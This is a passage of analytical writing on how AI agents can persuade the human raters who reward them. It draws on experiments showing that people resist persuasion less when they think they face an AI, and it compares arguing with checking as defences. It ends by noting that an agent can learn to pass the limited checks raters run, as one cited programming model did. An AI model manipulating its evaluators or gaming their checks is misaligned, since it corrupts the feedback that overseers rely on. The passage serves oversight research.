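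Whether scepticism helps people resist persuasion depends on the form it takes. In experiments reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), an AI tried to change people's minds while presenting itself as either an AI or a person. People argued back less when they thought they were talking to an AI, and were persuaded more. Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing another person's mind but see an AI as fixed, so they don't bother to argue and never rehearse the reasons for their own view. When participants were told that the AI could be persuaded, or were given the goal of persuading it, they argued more and the advantage of presenting as an AI shrank.

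This suggests that companies could make raters harder to persuade by asking them to argue with the agent. The advantage also disappeared when participants received a message they couldn't answer, which is closer to how most raters work. But this doesn't necessarily mean that an AI would find those raters harder to persuade. The experiments compared an AI that disclosed it was an AI with one posing as a person, and participants who couldn't answer couldn't argue with either. The advantage could have disappeared only because they became less resistant to the supposed person.

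Another drawback of arguing is that it strengthens whatever evaluators believed at the start, which makes them harder to correct if they were wrong. Suppose a rater approves 80 per cent of right answers and 60 per cent of wrong ones, and arguing lowers both rates by 10 points. The agent gets less approval, but replacing a wrong answer with a right one still raises its chance of approval by 20 points, so the reward favours accuracy no more than before.

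Checking can do better because it gives the rater information about the answer itself. A rater who runs a program or looks up a quotation can accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. But an agent can learn to pass the few checks that a rater has time for, as the programming model trained by Wen and colleagues did.
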